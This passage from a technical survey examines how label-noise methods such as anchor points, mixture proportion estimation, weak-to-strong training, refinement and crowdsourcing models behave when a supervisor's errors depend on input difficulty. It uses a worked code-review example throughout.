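π₀ = π̃₀(1 − π̃₁)/(1 − π̃₀π̃₁) and π₁ = π̃₁(1 − π̃₀)/(1 − π̃₀π̃₁),

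and subtracting it from the observed distributions leaves P₀ and P₁.

The limit on total contamination rules out a solution with the class names swapped. It is a weak requirement because labels only have to be right on average, which *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* contrasts with requiring them to be informative at every input. In the earlier variant of the four-cell example, errors on 95% of hard positives led the correction to reverse every hard label, yet total contamination is still only 27%.

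For more than two classes, *Decontamination of Mutual Contamination Models* (2017) replaces mutual irreducibility with joint irreducibility. The classes are jointly irreducible if a weighted sum of their distributions, with weights that add up to 1, can be a probability distribution only when no weight is negative. *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (2026) uses the same condition to identify the components of a mixture.

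### Irreducible classes without anchor points

Blanchard and colleagues show that two classes are mutually irreducible exactly when the clean posterior comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. If each class has anchor points that occur with positive probability, the posterior reaches both values, so the classes are mutually irreducible.

The converse is false, because classes can be mutually irreducible without having anchor points. Suppose each piece of code has a quality score, normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both classes, with a mean of 0 for faulty code and 2 for correct code. If the classes are equally common, a piece with a score of 4 is 99.75% likely to be correct, and one with a score of 6 is 99.995% likely. The probability keeps rising with the score but never reaches 1, so no piece is an anchor. The classes are still mutually irreducible, because the ratio of the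 correct-code density to the faulty-code density approaches 0 at low scores and grows without limit at high scores.

Irreducibility fails if the spreads differ. Suppose the scores of correct code have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. The wider distribution then has the higher density at very high and very low scores. The ratio of the density of correct code to that of faulty code is lowest at a score of −2/3, where it is 0.26. The distribution of correct code therefore contains the distribution of faulty code with a weight of 26%, and every piece of code has at least a 20% chance of being correct. The failure shrinks quickly as the means move apart. If they are 6 apart, the weight is 0.12%.

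Anchors still have a practical advantage. Blanchard and colleagues cite a result that no estimator of the maximal proportion can converge at a guaranteed speed for every pair of distributions. If each class has a region where the other never occurs, they can guarantee that the error shrinks at a rate of roughly √(log n / n). Sanderson and Scott argue in *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) that many real problems have such regions. For example, some handwritten digits are so clear that nobody could mistake them for another digit.

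### Testing each premise on the four-cell example

Irreducibility does not depend on the supervisor, and it holds in the four-cell example. Every input there has a definite answer, so no input belongs to both classes and the lowest density ratio is 0 in both directions. Total contamination is also acceptable at 23%, with 16.1% of the failures and 6.8% of the passes mislabelled.

The mixture equations fail because 78% of the correct code among the failures is hard, compared with 20% of all correct code. Liu and colleagues note that the mixture result carries over to label noise only if the transition matrix is the same across inputs.

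The developer can apply the method anyway. The lowest value of P̃₀/P̃₁ occurs at the easy positives, which are 3.6% of the failures and 86.4% of the passes, so π̃₀ is 0.041. The lowest value of P̃₁/P̃₀ occurs at the easy negatives and gives π̃₁ = 0.067. The formulas then give mislabelling rates of 3.9% for the failures and 6.4% for the passes. The rate for the passes is close to the truth, but the rate for the failures is too low. Out of 1,000 rejected pieces, 161 are correct, but the developer would expect only 39.

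The recovered classes show where the missing errors went:

| Cell | Share of failures | Recovered negative class | True negative class | Share of passes | Recovered positive class | True positive class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy positives | 3.6% | 0% | 0% | 86.4% | 92.3% | 80% |
| Easy negatives | 67.9% | 70.6% | 80% | 4.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Hard positives | 12.5% | 12.7% | 0% | 6.8% | 6.4% | 20% |
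| Hard negatives | 16.1% | 16.7% | 20% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 0% |

The method removes correct code from the failures in the same proportions as it appears among the passes, where easy positives outnumber hard ones by more than twelve to one. The subtraction has to stop when the easy positives run out, which happens almost at once, so it removes hardly any hard positives. Because it removes mostly easy positives, the share of hard positives rises from 12.5% of the failures to 12.7% of the supposedly clean negative class.

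Converted into error rates, the solution is 5% for each class, the same as the anchor estimator's and for the same reason.

The method works under the same conditions as correction by difficulty level if the developer applies it only to the hard inputs. It then gives the true figure of 44% for the share of hard failures that are really correct.

Blanchard and colleagues' experiments support the method where the random-draw premise is true. In one, they mixed pictures of handwritten 3s and 8s so that 10% of one set and 25% of the other came from the wrong digit. They estimated these proportions as 13% and 26%. But they chose the contaminating digits without regard to difficulty, so these results give little evidence about a supervisor who confuses only the badly written ones.

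### The most noise that random errors could explain

Without the irreducibility condition, many solutions fit the observed distributions. The simplest is that every mark is right. The mutually irreducible solution is at the other extreme. It has the largest total contamination of any solution to the contamination equations whose total is below 1, so Blanchard and colleagues call it maximally denoised.

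It also puts the two classes as far apart as possible, measured by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of inputs. In the four-cell example, this distance is 0.83 between passed and failed code and 0.92 between the recovered classes.

The true share of wrong failures is 16.1%, far above the maximum of about 3.9% that a developer might infer by treating the maximally denoised solution as a worst case. The true classes are also a distance of 1 apart, further than the recovered ones. This does not contradict the theorem, because its maximum covers only explanations in which the mislabelled inputs are random draws, and the true explanation is not of that kind. Among explanations that are, the largest share of wrong failures is 4.1%.

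The developer would not find a warning in the recovered classes either. One contains no easy positives and the other no easy negatives, so they are mutually irreducible, as the theorem requires. Blanchard and colleagues prove that every pair of distinct observed distributions has exactly one solution that meets both conditions, so no such pair can contradict them. As with the anchor estimator, the developer needs outside knowledge to detect the problem. For example, a developer who knows that every piece of code has a definite answer can tell that the recovered classes are wrong, because they overlap on the hard inputs.

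Blanchard and colleagues also argue that the irreducible solution is the natural choice. They consider rules that take two observed distributions and return contamination levels and clean classes, and they set four requirements. The rule should work for every pair of distinct distributions. It should treat the two classes alike. Its estimated contamination should not jump when the true contamination changes slightly. If it returns a pair of classes as clean, it should still return that pair after someone mixes the two slightly. Only the mutually irreducible solution meets all four. This is a good reason to prefer it when the errors are random and nothing else is known about the classes, but it has no bearing on whether a supervisor's errors are random.

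A co-training setup would make the errors random with respect to what the learner sees. Each item has two views that are independent of each other once the class is known. A weak classifier labels the items from the first view, and the learner trains on the second. Within each class, the classifier's errors are then independent of the second view, so the mixture equations hold. For code, a supervisor might judge only the output of test runs while the learner reads only the text. The independence would fail if long, complicated functions were also harder to test, which seems likely.

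### Positive examples that are not a random draw

Researchers have examined the random-draw premise most closely where errors go in only one direction. If reviewers never pass faulty code but fail some correct code, then all the code they pass is correct, and the code they fail is a mixture of correct and faulty. Learning from such labels is called learning from positive and unlabelled data. The same problem arises when naturalists record where they saw a species but not where it was absent.

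*In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) calls it a standard assumption that labelled and unlabelled positives have the same distribution. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, consider it false for most positive-unlabelled data. People may label certain positives because they are easier to obtain or more obviously positive. The supervisor in the four-cell example also mostly passes the easy positives.

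Methods that assume a random draw are fast, and they can be more accurate when the assumption is true. In *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024) labelled half of the positives in several datasets at random and compared a method that assumes a random draw with a more general one. On a sample from CIFAR-10, the first reached 81.0% accuracy in about 5 seconds, and the second reached 71.8% in 26 seconds.

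They therefore designed a test of the assumption. It compares the labelled positives with all positives, a set it has to reconstruct because nobody knows which unlabelled inputs are positive. A model first learns to predict which inputs have labels. The test then starts with the labelled inputs and adds the unlabelled ones with the highest predicted probability of having a label, until the set is as large as the positive class. Finally, it labels random parts of this set many times to measure how large a difference chance alone would produce.

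The procedure requires the share of positives to be known in advance. Suppose that no faulty code passes in the four-cell example, but the error rates on correct code stay at 5% and 70%. Then 41% of all inputs pass, and 7.3% of those that pass are hard. If the developer knows that half of the code is correct, the test reconstructs the positive class perfectly. Hard inputs make up 20% of that class, so with enough data the test rejects the assumption of a random draw.

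In practice, as Teisseyre and colleagues say, people usually replace the true share of correct code with an estimate. Suppose the developer estimates it by mixture proportion estimation, which itself assumes a random draw. The ratio of the density of all code to the density of passed code is lowest at the easy positives, where it is 0.40/0.927, so the estimate is 43% instead of 50%. The reconstructed positive class then contains all the easy positives but fewer than a third of the hard ones. Only 7.3% of it is hard, the same as among the passes, so the test detects no problem. To avoid this circularity, the developer needs the share of correct code from a source that does not depend on the assumption under test.

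### When irreducibility itself fails

Ambiguity, unlike difficulty, can make irreducibility false. The condition fails when every input that is typical of one class could also belong to the other, by a margin that never shrinks to zero. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, give three examples:

- A detector measures the energies of gamma rays from caesium-137. Background radiation covers a wider range that includes all of those energies, so no single energy proves that a gamma ray came from the caesium.
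- A company wants to predict who will buy a product. However promising a customer's recorded characteristics are, the chance of a purchase may never come close to 1.
- A health survey asks about a condition that people in every group under-report. No set of characteristics then makes a report nearly certain.

This is similar to the earlier case of code without its specification, where no piece is more than 80% likely to be correct. If half of the code is correct, the faulty class contains a 25% share of the distribution of correct code, and a method that assumes irreducibility will count that share as mislabelled.

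Sanderson and Scott show that irreducibility matters because clean examples are missing. With a clean sample of each of two classes, a developer can estimate each class's share of a new, unlabelled set as long as the two class distributions differ at all.

Zhu and colleagues replace irreducibility with knowledge about the clean posterior in one region. Let H be the positive class, F the distribution of all inputs and A any set of inputs on which H has positive density. If s is the highest probability of being positive within A, then

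κ = s · min f(x)/h(x), over the inputs x in A.

Irreducibility is the special case in which A covers every input that H can produce and s = 1. Suppose 40% of some code is correct and no piece has more than an 80% chance of being correct. The ordinary method estimates the correct share as 40%/0.8 = 50%, which is too high. A developer who knows the 80% maximum can multiply the estimate by 0.8 to get 40%.

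The knowledge could come from an annotator who is an expert on only some of the inputs, and it need not be exact. Using an upper bound on each input's probability of being positive never increases the bias and may reduce it. Zhu and colleagues keep each input from F with a probability equal to its bound and discard the rest. They apply an existing method to the inputs they kept, then multiply the result by the share kept. On simulated gamma-ray data, this cut the average error of Ramaswamy and colleagues' method from 16.3 percentage points to 4.2.

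The new condition repairs failures caused by ambiguity, but it still assumes that H is the true positive class. With errors that depend on difficulty, the developer has only the positives that passed. In the one-directional version of the four-cell example, if an expert rightly confirms that the easy positives are certainly correct, so that s = 1 there, the formula gives 0.40/0.927, or 43%, instead of the true 50%. If the expert rightly confirms the hard positives instead, also with s = 1, the formula gives 137%, because they are 10% of all code but only 7.3% of the passes.

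Zhu and colleagues consider a case in which the chance of a report depends on the person. They assume that nobody falsely reports a condition, and that the researcher knows how likely people are to report it in some group that certainly has it. In the code example, the developer would know that reviewers pass 95% of the easy positives or 30% of the hard ones. The formula then gives 0.95 × 43% = 41% in the first case and 0.30 × 137% = 41% in the second. Both results are the share of code that passes, not the share that is correct. In public health, the equivalent figure is useful for planning in a population that nobody has surveyed, but the developer already has it from counting the marks. To get from 41% to the 50% that is correct, the developer must also know that reviewers pass 82% of all correct code, including the hard pieces, and can't work that out from the marks alone.

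## What the labels still settle when errors follow difficulty

A developer who can't recover the supervisor's error rates may still be able to train a good model, because deciding whether to pass a piece of code takes less information than estimating the probability that it is correct. Suppose reviewers err on 2% of short functions and 45% of long ones. No single matrix of error rates describes both lengths, but in a large enough pool, most reviewers pass each correct function and fail each faulty one. A model that predicts the majority mark is therefore right about every function, including the long ones.

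### The one-half threshold

When an input has a definite answer and there are two possible labels, the majority label is correct if the supervisor's error rate on that input is below one half. Below that point, the rate can vary freely between inputs and between classes. With ten classes, as Zhu and colleagues note in *Label Noise*, the correct label can still be the most common when almost 90% of the labels are wrong, as long as the wrong answers are spread evenly. When they corrupted the labels of handwritten digits in this way, a network trained without correcting for the errors stayed accurate until close to 90% of the labels were wrong, then failed abruptly.

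Ambiguous inputs need a stronger condition. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, consider a supervisor whose chance of a wrong label at input x is f(x), whichever class is the true one. The identity between the two posteriors then becomes

η̃(x) − ½ = (1 − 2f(x)) · (η(x) − ½).

If f(x) is below one half, the clean and noisy posteriors are on the same side of one half, so the majority mark is the best available decision. This can fail if the supervisor's error rate differs between classes. Suppose a piece of code has a 60% chance of being correct, and reviewers fail 40% of correct pieces like it and pass 10% of faulty ones. Then a reviewer has only a 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40% chance of passing it, although both error rates are below one half. Zhu and colleagues prove that equal error rates are both necessary and sufficient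 for a guarantee that covers every possible clean posterior.

The guarantee also applies only to decisions made at a threshold of one half. A cautious developer might want to pass code only if it is at least 90% likely to be correct, and would then need to know the reviewers' error rate, f(x). By Menon and colleagues' formula, the pass rate must be at least 0.9 − 0.8f(x), which is 86% where reviewers err 5% of the time and 66% where they err 30% of the time.

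Varying error rates can also mislead a developer who is choosing between imperfect models. A constant error rate preserves the ranking of rules, as Diochnos explains, but when rates vary, only the best rule is sure to keep its rank. Suppose one model is wrong on 5% of the inputs, all easy ones on which reviewers err 5% of the time. Its mistakes add 5% × 0.9 = 4.5 points of disagreement. Another model is wrong on 10% of the inputs, all hard ones on which reviewers err 40% of the time. Its mistakes add only 10% × 0.2 = 2 points, so it scores better against the reviewers' marks even though it is wrong twice as often.

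### Relative signal strength

Zhu and colleagues measure how well the marks support the right decision at each input. With two labels, their relative signal strength is

M(x) = max{ (η̃(x) − ½) / (η(x) − ½), 0 }.

The denominator is how far the truth leans towards one label, and the numerator is how far the marks lean the same way. If the marks lean the wrong way, the ratio is negative and the strength is 0. (At an input whose clean posterior is exactly one half, either answer is equally good, and the strength counts as infinite.)

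For an input with a definite answer, the strength is 1 minus twice the error rate, or 0 if that is negative. In the four-cell example, the strength is 0.9 for easy positives and easy negatives, only slightly lower at 0.8 for hard negatives, and 0 for hard positives.

Now fix a minimum strength κ above 0, and let ε be the share of inputs that don't exceed it. Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound on excess error, which is how much more often a learner errs than the best possible rule. With K classes and no further assumptions, no learner can guarantee an excess error below

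ε(K − 1)/K,

plus a term that shrinks as the number of labels grows. To prove it, they put the whole share ε on one input and let the supervisor always give it label 1, whatever its true label. The data are then the same for all K possible true labels, so any answer the learner gives is right for only one of them. With two classes and ε = 10%, the bound is 5%.

They also prove an upper bound for a learner that ignores the noise and picks the rule that agrees best with the labels. If the rules it can choose from include the one that always predicts each input's majority label, its excess error is at most ε plus a term that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(κ√n) for n labels. A weak signal therefore requires more labels but doesn't prevent learning. If the error rate on hard negatives rose from 10% to 45%, their signal strength would fall from 0.8 to 0.1, and keeping that term the same size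 would take about 64 times as many labels.

The two bounds differ by a factor of two when there are two classes. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to the learner having no information about where the signal is weak. If it could identify those inputs, it could guess at random on them and be wrong on only half of them on average.

Both bounds apply to guarantees over a whole class of problems, and a learner with better information can beat them on a particular problem. In the four-cell example, correcting by difficulty level beats them, while correcting with anchor points or average error rates leads to the same decisions as ignoring the noise.

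### Bounds based on the amount of noise

The lower bound uses a supervisor who ignores the true label at the crucial input, but a lower bound also holds without such a supervisor. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) rules out such supervisors by requiring the two error rates at every input to sum to at most ρ, which is below 1. It also assumes that each class has an anchor point. Under these assumptions, no learner can guarantee an excess error below ρ/16, however many labels it has.

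The proof uses three inputs, two of which are anchors. When ρ = 0.4, the third input could be in either of two worlds. In the first, it has a 62.5% chance of being correct, and reviewers fail 20% of correct pieces like it. In the second, it has a 37.5% chance, and reviewers pass 20% of faulty pieces like it. Half of the reviewers pass it in either world, but the best decision is to pass it in the first and reject it in the second. The anchors only show how often reviewers err on those two inputs, which doesn't help with the third.

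When ρ is small, this argument works only if the third input is ambiguous. If that input had a definite answer, an error rate of at most 40% would leave most of its labels correct. Human errors on hard but unambiguous code are therefore less damaging than the bound suggests, unless most of the labels for an input are wrong.

Im and Grigas also find that ignoring the noise adds at most 3ρ of excess error, so both bounds grow in proportion to ρ. They conclude that more elaborate corrections are unnecessary unless the developer can make further assumptions. But ρ is a crude measure. In the four-cell example, the error rates on hard inputs sum to 0.8, so the upper bound is 240%, which rules out nothing, whereas relative signal strength gives 10%. A supervisor who errs 45% of the time on every input has an even higher ρ of 0.9, even though the majority mark is always right.

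### Finding the best rule

The upper bound assumes that the learner can find the rule that agrees best with the marks, which may take too much computation. Theorists have studied this problem for linear rules, which divide inputs with a flat boundary, when error rates vary but stay below one half. Suppose reviewers err on 5% of the easy four fifths of the inputs and on 40% of the rest, so the correct rule disagrees with 12% of the marks. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Zarifis, 2025) reports that a learner with unlimited computing time needs few more labels to get close to that 12% than it would without noise. But earlier work gives strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a disagreement rate below the reviewers' highest error rate, here 40%. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022)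 notes that the known efficient algorithms have this limit even when the best achievable rate is far lower.

With a constant error rate, the average and highest rates are the same, so this gap disappears. Variation with difficulty therefore does harm even if the majority is always right. These are worst-case results, however, and results on real data can be much better.

In their own experiments, for example, Zhu and colleagues took a network that had learned to represent pictures without labels, kept it fixed, and trained only a linear classifier on top, ignoring the label noise. On the version of CIFAR-10N in which 40% of the labels are wrong, the classifier classified 95.7% of the test pictures correctly, while a more elaborate method reached 96.3%. On the human labels for the 100-class version, it reached 83.2%, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier method. Training a whole network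 on the noisy labels did much worse, because it memorises wrong labels.

They also estimated that the signal is zero on at most 4% of the pictures, so nearly all of the wrong labels were on pictures where the right label was still the most likely one to be given. They made this estimate by training one classifier on the true labels and another on the noisy ones, then comparing their predictions. A developer without true labels can't do this. The figure also comes from everyday pictures, so it is weak evidence about code with subtle faults.

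### A student that beats its supervisor

Suppose a student trained on unlimited marks from the four-cell example learns the majority mark for every input. The table compares its errors with the supervisor's, as percentages of all inputs.

| Cell | Share of inputs | Relative signal strength | Supervisor's errors | Student's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy positives | 40% | 0.9 | 2 | 0 |
| Easy negatives | 40% | 0.9 | 2 | 0 |
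| Hard positives | 10% | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Hard negatives | 10% | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| All inputs | 100% | | 12 | 10 |

The student errs on 10% of all inputs and the supervisor on 12%, but on hard inputs the student errs 50% of the time and the supervisor 40%. The student always gives the label that the supervisor gives most often for that kind of input, so it avoids the supervisor's occasional errors but makes its frequent ones every time. For example, the supervisor accepts 30% of the hard positives, while the student rejects them all.

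Research on weak-to-strong training often reports a single figure that can hide this. As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains, the performance gap recovered compares the student's improvement over its supervisor with the improvement that training on true labels would have brought:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

In the example, with a ceiling of 100%, this is (90 − 88)/(100 − 88) = 17%. It is 100% on easy inputs alone and (50 − 60)/(100 − 60) = −25% on hard inputs alone. If the supervisor's error rate on easy inputs rose to 20%, the overall figure would rise to 58%, although the student's decisions would stay the same. A developer who wants to know whether a student has learned to judge hard code has to test it on hard code with true labels.

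A student doesn't have to inherit every majority-wrong error, because it may be unable to represent some of them. Suppose the student can tell correct code from faulty code but can't tell hard code from easy code. The labels pass 82% of correct code and 6% of faulty code, so the student passes only correct code and makes no errors. The labels pass 20% of hard code, so a student that can recognise hard code but can't tell which of it is correct rejects all of it and again errs on 10% of the inputs.

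Li and Cai prove a general version of this for numerical scores and linear students whose training amounts to a projection. The student inherits the part of the supervisor's error it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, the supervisors have a mean squared error of 5 in each of two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether it can represent the largest component of the supervisors' errors. This is a reason for concern about highly capable students, which can represent more of their supervisors' errors. The network trained on a million clothing pictures had already learned to predict many of its labellers' mistakes.

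Capable students may also bring knowledge of their own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) looks to differences between the student's and teacher's knowledge to explain how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% after training on labels from a teacher with 70%. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show in a simplified model that a student can learn easy features from its teacher and use its earlier training to learn hard ones that the teacher can't capture. If that happened with code, the student could get hard positives right, but the improvement would have to come from its earlier training, because the marks on those inputs would still count against the right answer. A rise in average accuracy doesn't show whether this has happened or the student has only removed scattered errors.

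### Where the majority is wrong

Relative signal strength depends on the clean posterior, so the developer can't compute it from the marks. With a pass rate of 0.30, the strength is 0 if the code is correct and 0.4 if it is faulty. The developer can't rely on close votes as a warning either, since nine in ten programmers accepted the incorrect assertion about the two lists.

Knowing the supervisor's overall accuracy would help a little. If every piece of code has a definite answer and the majority were always right, the supervisor's error rate would equal the share of minority marks, which is 2 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 8%. A developer who learned elsewhere that the true rate is 12% would know that the majority must be wrong on some inputs. The extra 4 points could come from all the hard positives, from half of the hard negatives, or from a few of the easy inputs. The majority could be wrong on 4.4%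 to 10% of the inputs, and the developer couldn't tell from the marks which ones.

The marks may still rank the inputs correctly. In the example, the pass rates are 0.95 for easy positives, 0.30 for hard positives, 0.10 for hard negatives and 0.05 for easy negatives, so all the correct code ranks above all the faulty code. If the developer knew that half of the code is correct, passing the top half would classify every piece correctly, including the hard positives.

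Menon and colleagues prove that the order is preserved under a noise model meant to describe human annotators. The model assumes that errors become more likely towards the boundary between the classes, that the two error rates at each input sum to less than 1, and that the difference between them changes in only one direction along the ranking. This is weaker than requiring the majority to be right, but just as hard to check. In the earlier variant where reviewers fail 95% of hard positives, passing the top half would misclassify every hard input.

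### Refining the labels with the stronger model

Developers can also use label refinement, in which the stronger model sees examples with the weak supervisor's labels and then produces new labels for training. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) analyses why this leaves some of the bias in place.

They describe a language model as a mixture of "concepts", or hidden ways of answering, such as different personas. The strong model already contains the desired concept but mixes it with others in the wrong proportions. The weak labels show which concept the developer wants, but the supervisor makes errors in applying it. Training directly on these labels passes those errors on to the strong model, and adding the strong model's original answers to the training data brings in the wrong mixture.

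Refinement uses the weak labels as evidence about the desired concept, and the strong model then answers in its own way. The probability that it uses concept k is

Σ over k′ of (desired share of k′) × (chance of inferring k when the examples come from k′).

The refined labels are unbiased only if the inferred shares match the desired ones. In general, a wrong concept keeps some weight unless the weak labels would be impossible under it. When the model corrects one label at a time, this weight shrinks rapidly as the supervisor's answers diverge from those the model would predict under the wrong concept. Refinement therefore works well when the supervisor's errors don't resemble another plausible way of answering.

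Errors on hard inputs may closely resemble correct labels under a different standard. Suppose the strong model considers two standards for reviewing code. The looser one passes any code that meets the specification, and the stricter one also requires the code to be easy to follow. The model assumes that reviewers make 10% errors under either standard. The standards disagree only about hard positives, and the supervisor in the four-cell example will fail about seven of every ten of these and pass three. Each fail is nine times as likely under the stricter standard, and each pass is nine times as likely under the looser one, so ten marks favour the stricter standard by 9⁷/9³, or 6,561 to 1. More marks would increase the model's confidence in the wrong refined labels. A model that accounted for the 70% error rate could avoid the mistake, but Somerstep and colleagues consider it unreasonable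 to expect a base model to know the supervisor's exact bias.

They do describe an idealised procedure that converges on the right answers. It estimates each concept separately from the strong model's data, estimates the desired proportions from the weak labels, and then matches the two sets of concepts. In a small experiment, they used weaker models to teach GPT-4o-mini a persona. Direct training on the weak labels reduced its accuracy, while refinement preserved accuracy but transferred the persona only partly. A simple version of the idealised procedure preserved accuracy and transferred the persona. It grouped the strong model's answers into clusters and trained on the cluster closest to the weak labels.

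The matching step works only if the supervisor's version of each concept is closer to the right concept than to any other. In the code example, the strong model predicts that reviewers will fail 10% of hard positives under the looser standard and 90% under the stricter one. The actual rate of 70% is closer to 90%, so the procedure would choose the wrong standard. It would choose the right one only if reviewers failed fewer than half of the hard positives.

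## Several supervisors for the same input

If several reviewers mark the same piece of code, the developer learns how often they agree as well as the code's pass rate. Liu and colleagues prove that three labels per input are enough to identify T(x), but two are not. Their result requires that the labels all follow the same matrix T(x), that they are independent of one another given the input and its true label, and that T(x) is invertible. T(x) is then unique up to a renaming of the classes.

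With two classes, an input has three unknowns: the probability that the code is correct and the two error rates. Two interchangeable reviewers supply only two numbers, the chance that one of them passes the code and the chance that both do. A third reviewer adds the chance that all three do. Liu and colleagues give two explanations that match on the first two numbers, to within rounding. They differ on the third:

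| Probability that the code is correct | Reviewers fail correct code | Reviewers pass faulty code | One reviewer passes it | Two both pass it | Three all pass it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 20% | 62% | 46% | 36.1% |
| 80% | 24.2% | 7% | 62% | 46% | 34.8% |

The general proof uses a theorem on hidden classes that Joseph Kruskal published in the 1970s. Suppose a hidden variable takes K values, each with positive probability, and we observe p other variables that are independent given the hidden one. For each observed variable, write a matrix whose rows are its distributions under the K hidden values. The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest number r such that every set of r rows is linearly independent. If the Kruskal ranks of the p matrices add up to at least

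2K + p − 1,

the observations determine all the matrices, apart from the names of the hidden values. In label noise, the hidden variable is the true label and the observed ones are the three supervisor labels, each with matrix T(x). An invertible T(x) has Kruskal rank K, so the sum is 3K, which is at least 2K + 2 whenever there are two or more classes.

### When the true label doesn't vary

Kruskal's theorem applies at a single input only if every hidden value has positive probability there, so the input must be ambiguous. Suppose many customers submit the same function with different specifications. The learner sees only the function, while three reviewers also see each customer's specification. The function is correct for some customers and faulty for others, and the learner can infer from the pattern of agreement among reviewers how they treat it in both cases.

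A given piece of code with a precise specification is either correct or faulty. If each reviewer independently passes it with probability q, two reviewers both pass it with probability q² and three all pass it with probability q³, so adding reviewers only measures q more precisely. Knowing q gives one row of T(x), but the reviews don't show whether that row is the one for correct code or the one for faulty code. A pass rate of 0.7 therefore fits both.

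Repeated labels can test the third reading of that pass rate, in which the code is ambiguous. If two independent reviewers mark the same function each time it comes back, both pass it 49% of the time under either definite reading and 58% of the time under the ambiguous one. The developer can then tell ambiguity from supervisor difficulty, but still can't tell whether a minority or a majority of the marks are wrong.

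The renaming of classes is also harder to fix at definite inputs than at ambiguous ones. At an ambiguous input, it is enough to assume that the two error rates sum to less than 1, since the swapped solution violates this. At a definite input, as with single labels, that assumption doesn't rule out a supervisor who is usually wrong, so the developer would have to assume that most reviewers are right about that particular input.

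The theorem also assumes that the reviewers mark independently. If two reviewers copy the third, all three marks always agree, and the only explanation the theorem allows is that the input is ambiguous and the reviewers never err. Liu and colleagues warn that labels from additional trained models are likely to become dependent because the models are trained similarly.

### Pooling inputs

Most methods for combining labels get around the problem of definite answers by pooling inputs. The true label then varies across the dataset even if it is fixed at each input. The standard version is the Dawid-Skene model of 1979, which its inventors designed for estimating patients' true responses from recorded answers. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, describe it as follows. Each annotator m has a fixed matrix of error rates, and the annotators' labels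 are independent given the true class:

P(Ỹ₁ = k₁, …, Ỹ_M = k_M) = Σₖ P(Y = k) · Πₘ P(Ỹₘ = kₘ | Y = k).

According to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of the field, three annotators with invertible matrices are enough to identify this model if they label enough of the same items. Ibrahim and colleagues show that pairs of annotators can be enough if, for each class, some annotator almost never gives that label to an item from another class, even if nobody knows which annotator that is.

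Such an annotator's labels work like anchor points and have the same weakness. Suppose one reviewer never passes faulty code but otherwise errs like the supervisor in the four-cell example. Everything this reviewer passes is correct, so the developer can use that code to estimate how often a second reviewer with the example's error rates fails correct code. The estimate is 10%, but the true rate is 18%, because only 7% of the code the first reviewer passes is hard.

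The model goes wrong here because it assumes that errors are independent given the true class. Reviewers can work in separate rooms and still violate this, because they are looking at the same code, and hard code makes all of them more likely to err. In the four-cell example, each of two supervisors errs on 18% of true positives, so independence would have both err on 0.18² = 3.2% of them. The actual figure is

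0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.70² = 10%.

Suppose three interchangeable reviewers with the example's error rates mark every input, and the developer fits the Dawid-Skene model to unlimited data.

| | Dawid-Skene estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code that is correct | 42% | 50% |
| Reviewers fail correct code | 6% | 18% |
| Reviewers pass faulty code | 8% | 6% |
| Three "faulty" marks are all wrong | 0.02% | 7.6% |

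These estimates reproduce the marks exactly. Three interchangeable marks supply three numbers and the model has three unknowns, so no amount of such data would show that the model is wrong. A fourth reviewer would reveal the misfit in principle, but the difference would be small. All four reviewers would pass 32.7% of the code, and the fitted model predicts 32.4%.

The misfit does show up in real data with more raters. *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) fitted the model to five dentists' judgments of whether about 4,000 X-rays showed tooth decay. The model predicted that the dentists would split fairly evenly on more X-rays than they did. It also predicted too many fairly even splits among nearly 200 online workers who judged whether one sentence implies another.

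Voting fares no better on the hard positives. If three reviewers vote on one, the majority is wrong with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78%,

compared with 70% for a single reviewer.

| Number of votes | Majority wrong on hard positives | Majority wrong on all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 78% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 84% | 8.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 9.0% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 10.0% |

The first few votes remove scattered errors, as training on the majority mark did for the student. Further votes mostly add errors on the hard positives. A developer who tracked only overall accuracy would see the move from one vote to five as an improvement.

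Collecting several labels also makes it possible to train on aggregated labels, such as majority votes. In *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, Cheng and Duchi (2026) prove that this can lead to the best rule in cases where training on raw labels fails, for instance because the model's form is slightly wrong. But they define the best answer at an input by the distribution of its labels, so for hard positives in the example, the best answer is "negative".

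### Adding difficulty to the model

A natural repair is to treat difficulty as part of the hidden class, which gives the four-cell example four hidden classes instead of two. A label with two possible values has a Kruskal rank of at most 2, so Kruskal's condition becomes 2p ≥ 2 × 4 + p − 1, which holds with seven or more labels per input. With seven independent labels for each piece of code and unlimited data, the developer could recover all four pass rates (0.95, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05) and the share of inputs with each rate.

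But the theorem doesn't determine the names of the four hidden classes, so we can't tell from it whether the group with a pass rate of 0.30 is correct or faulty.

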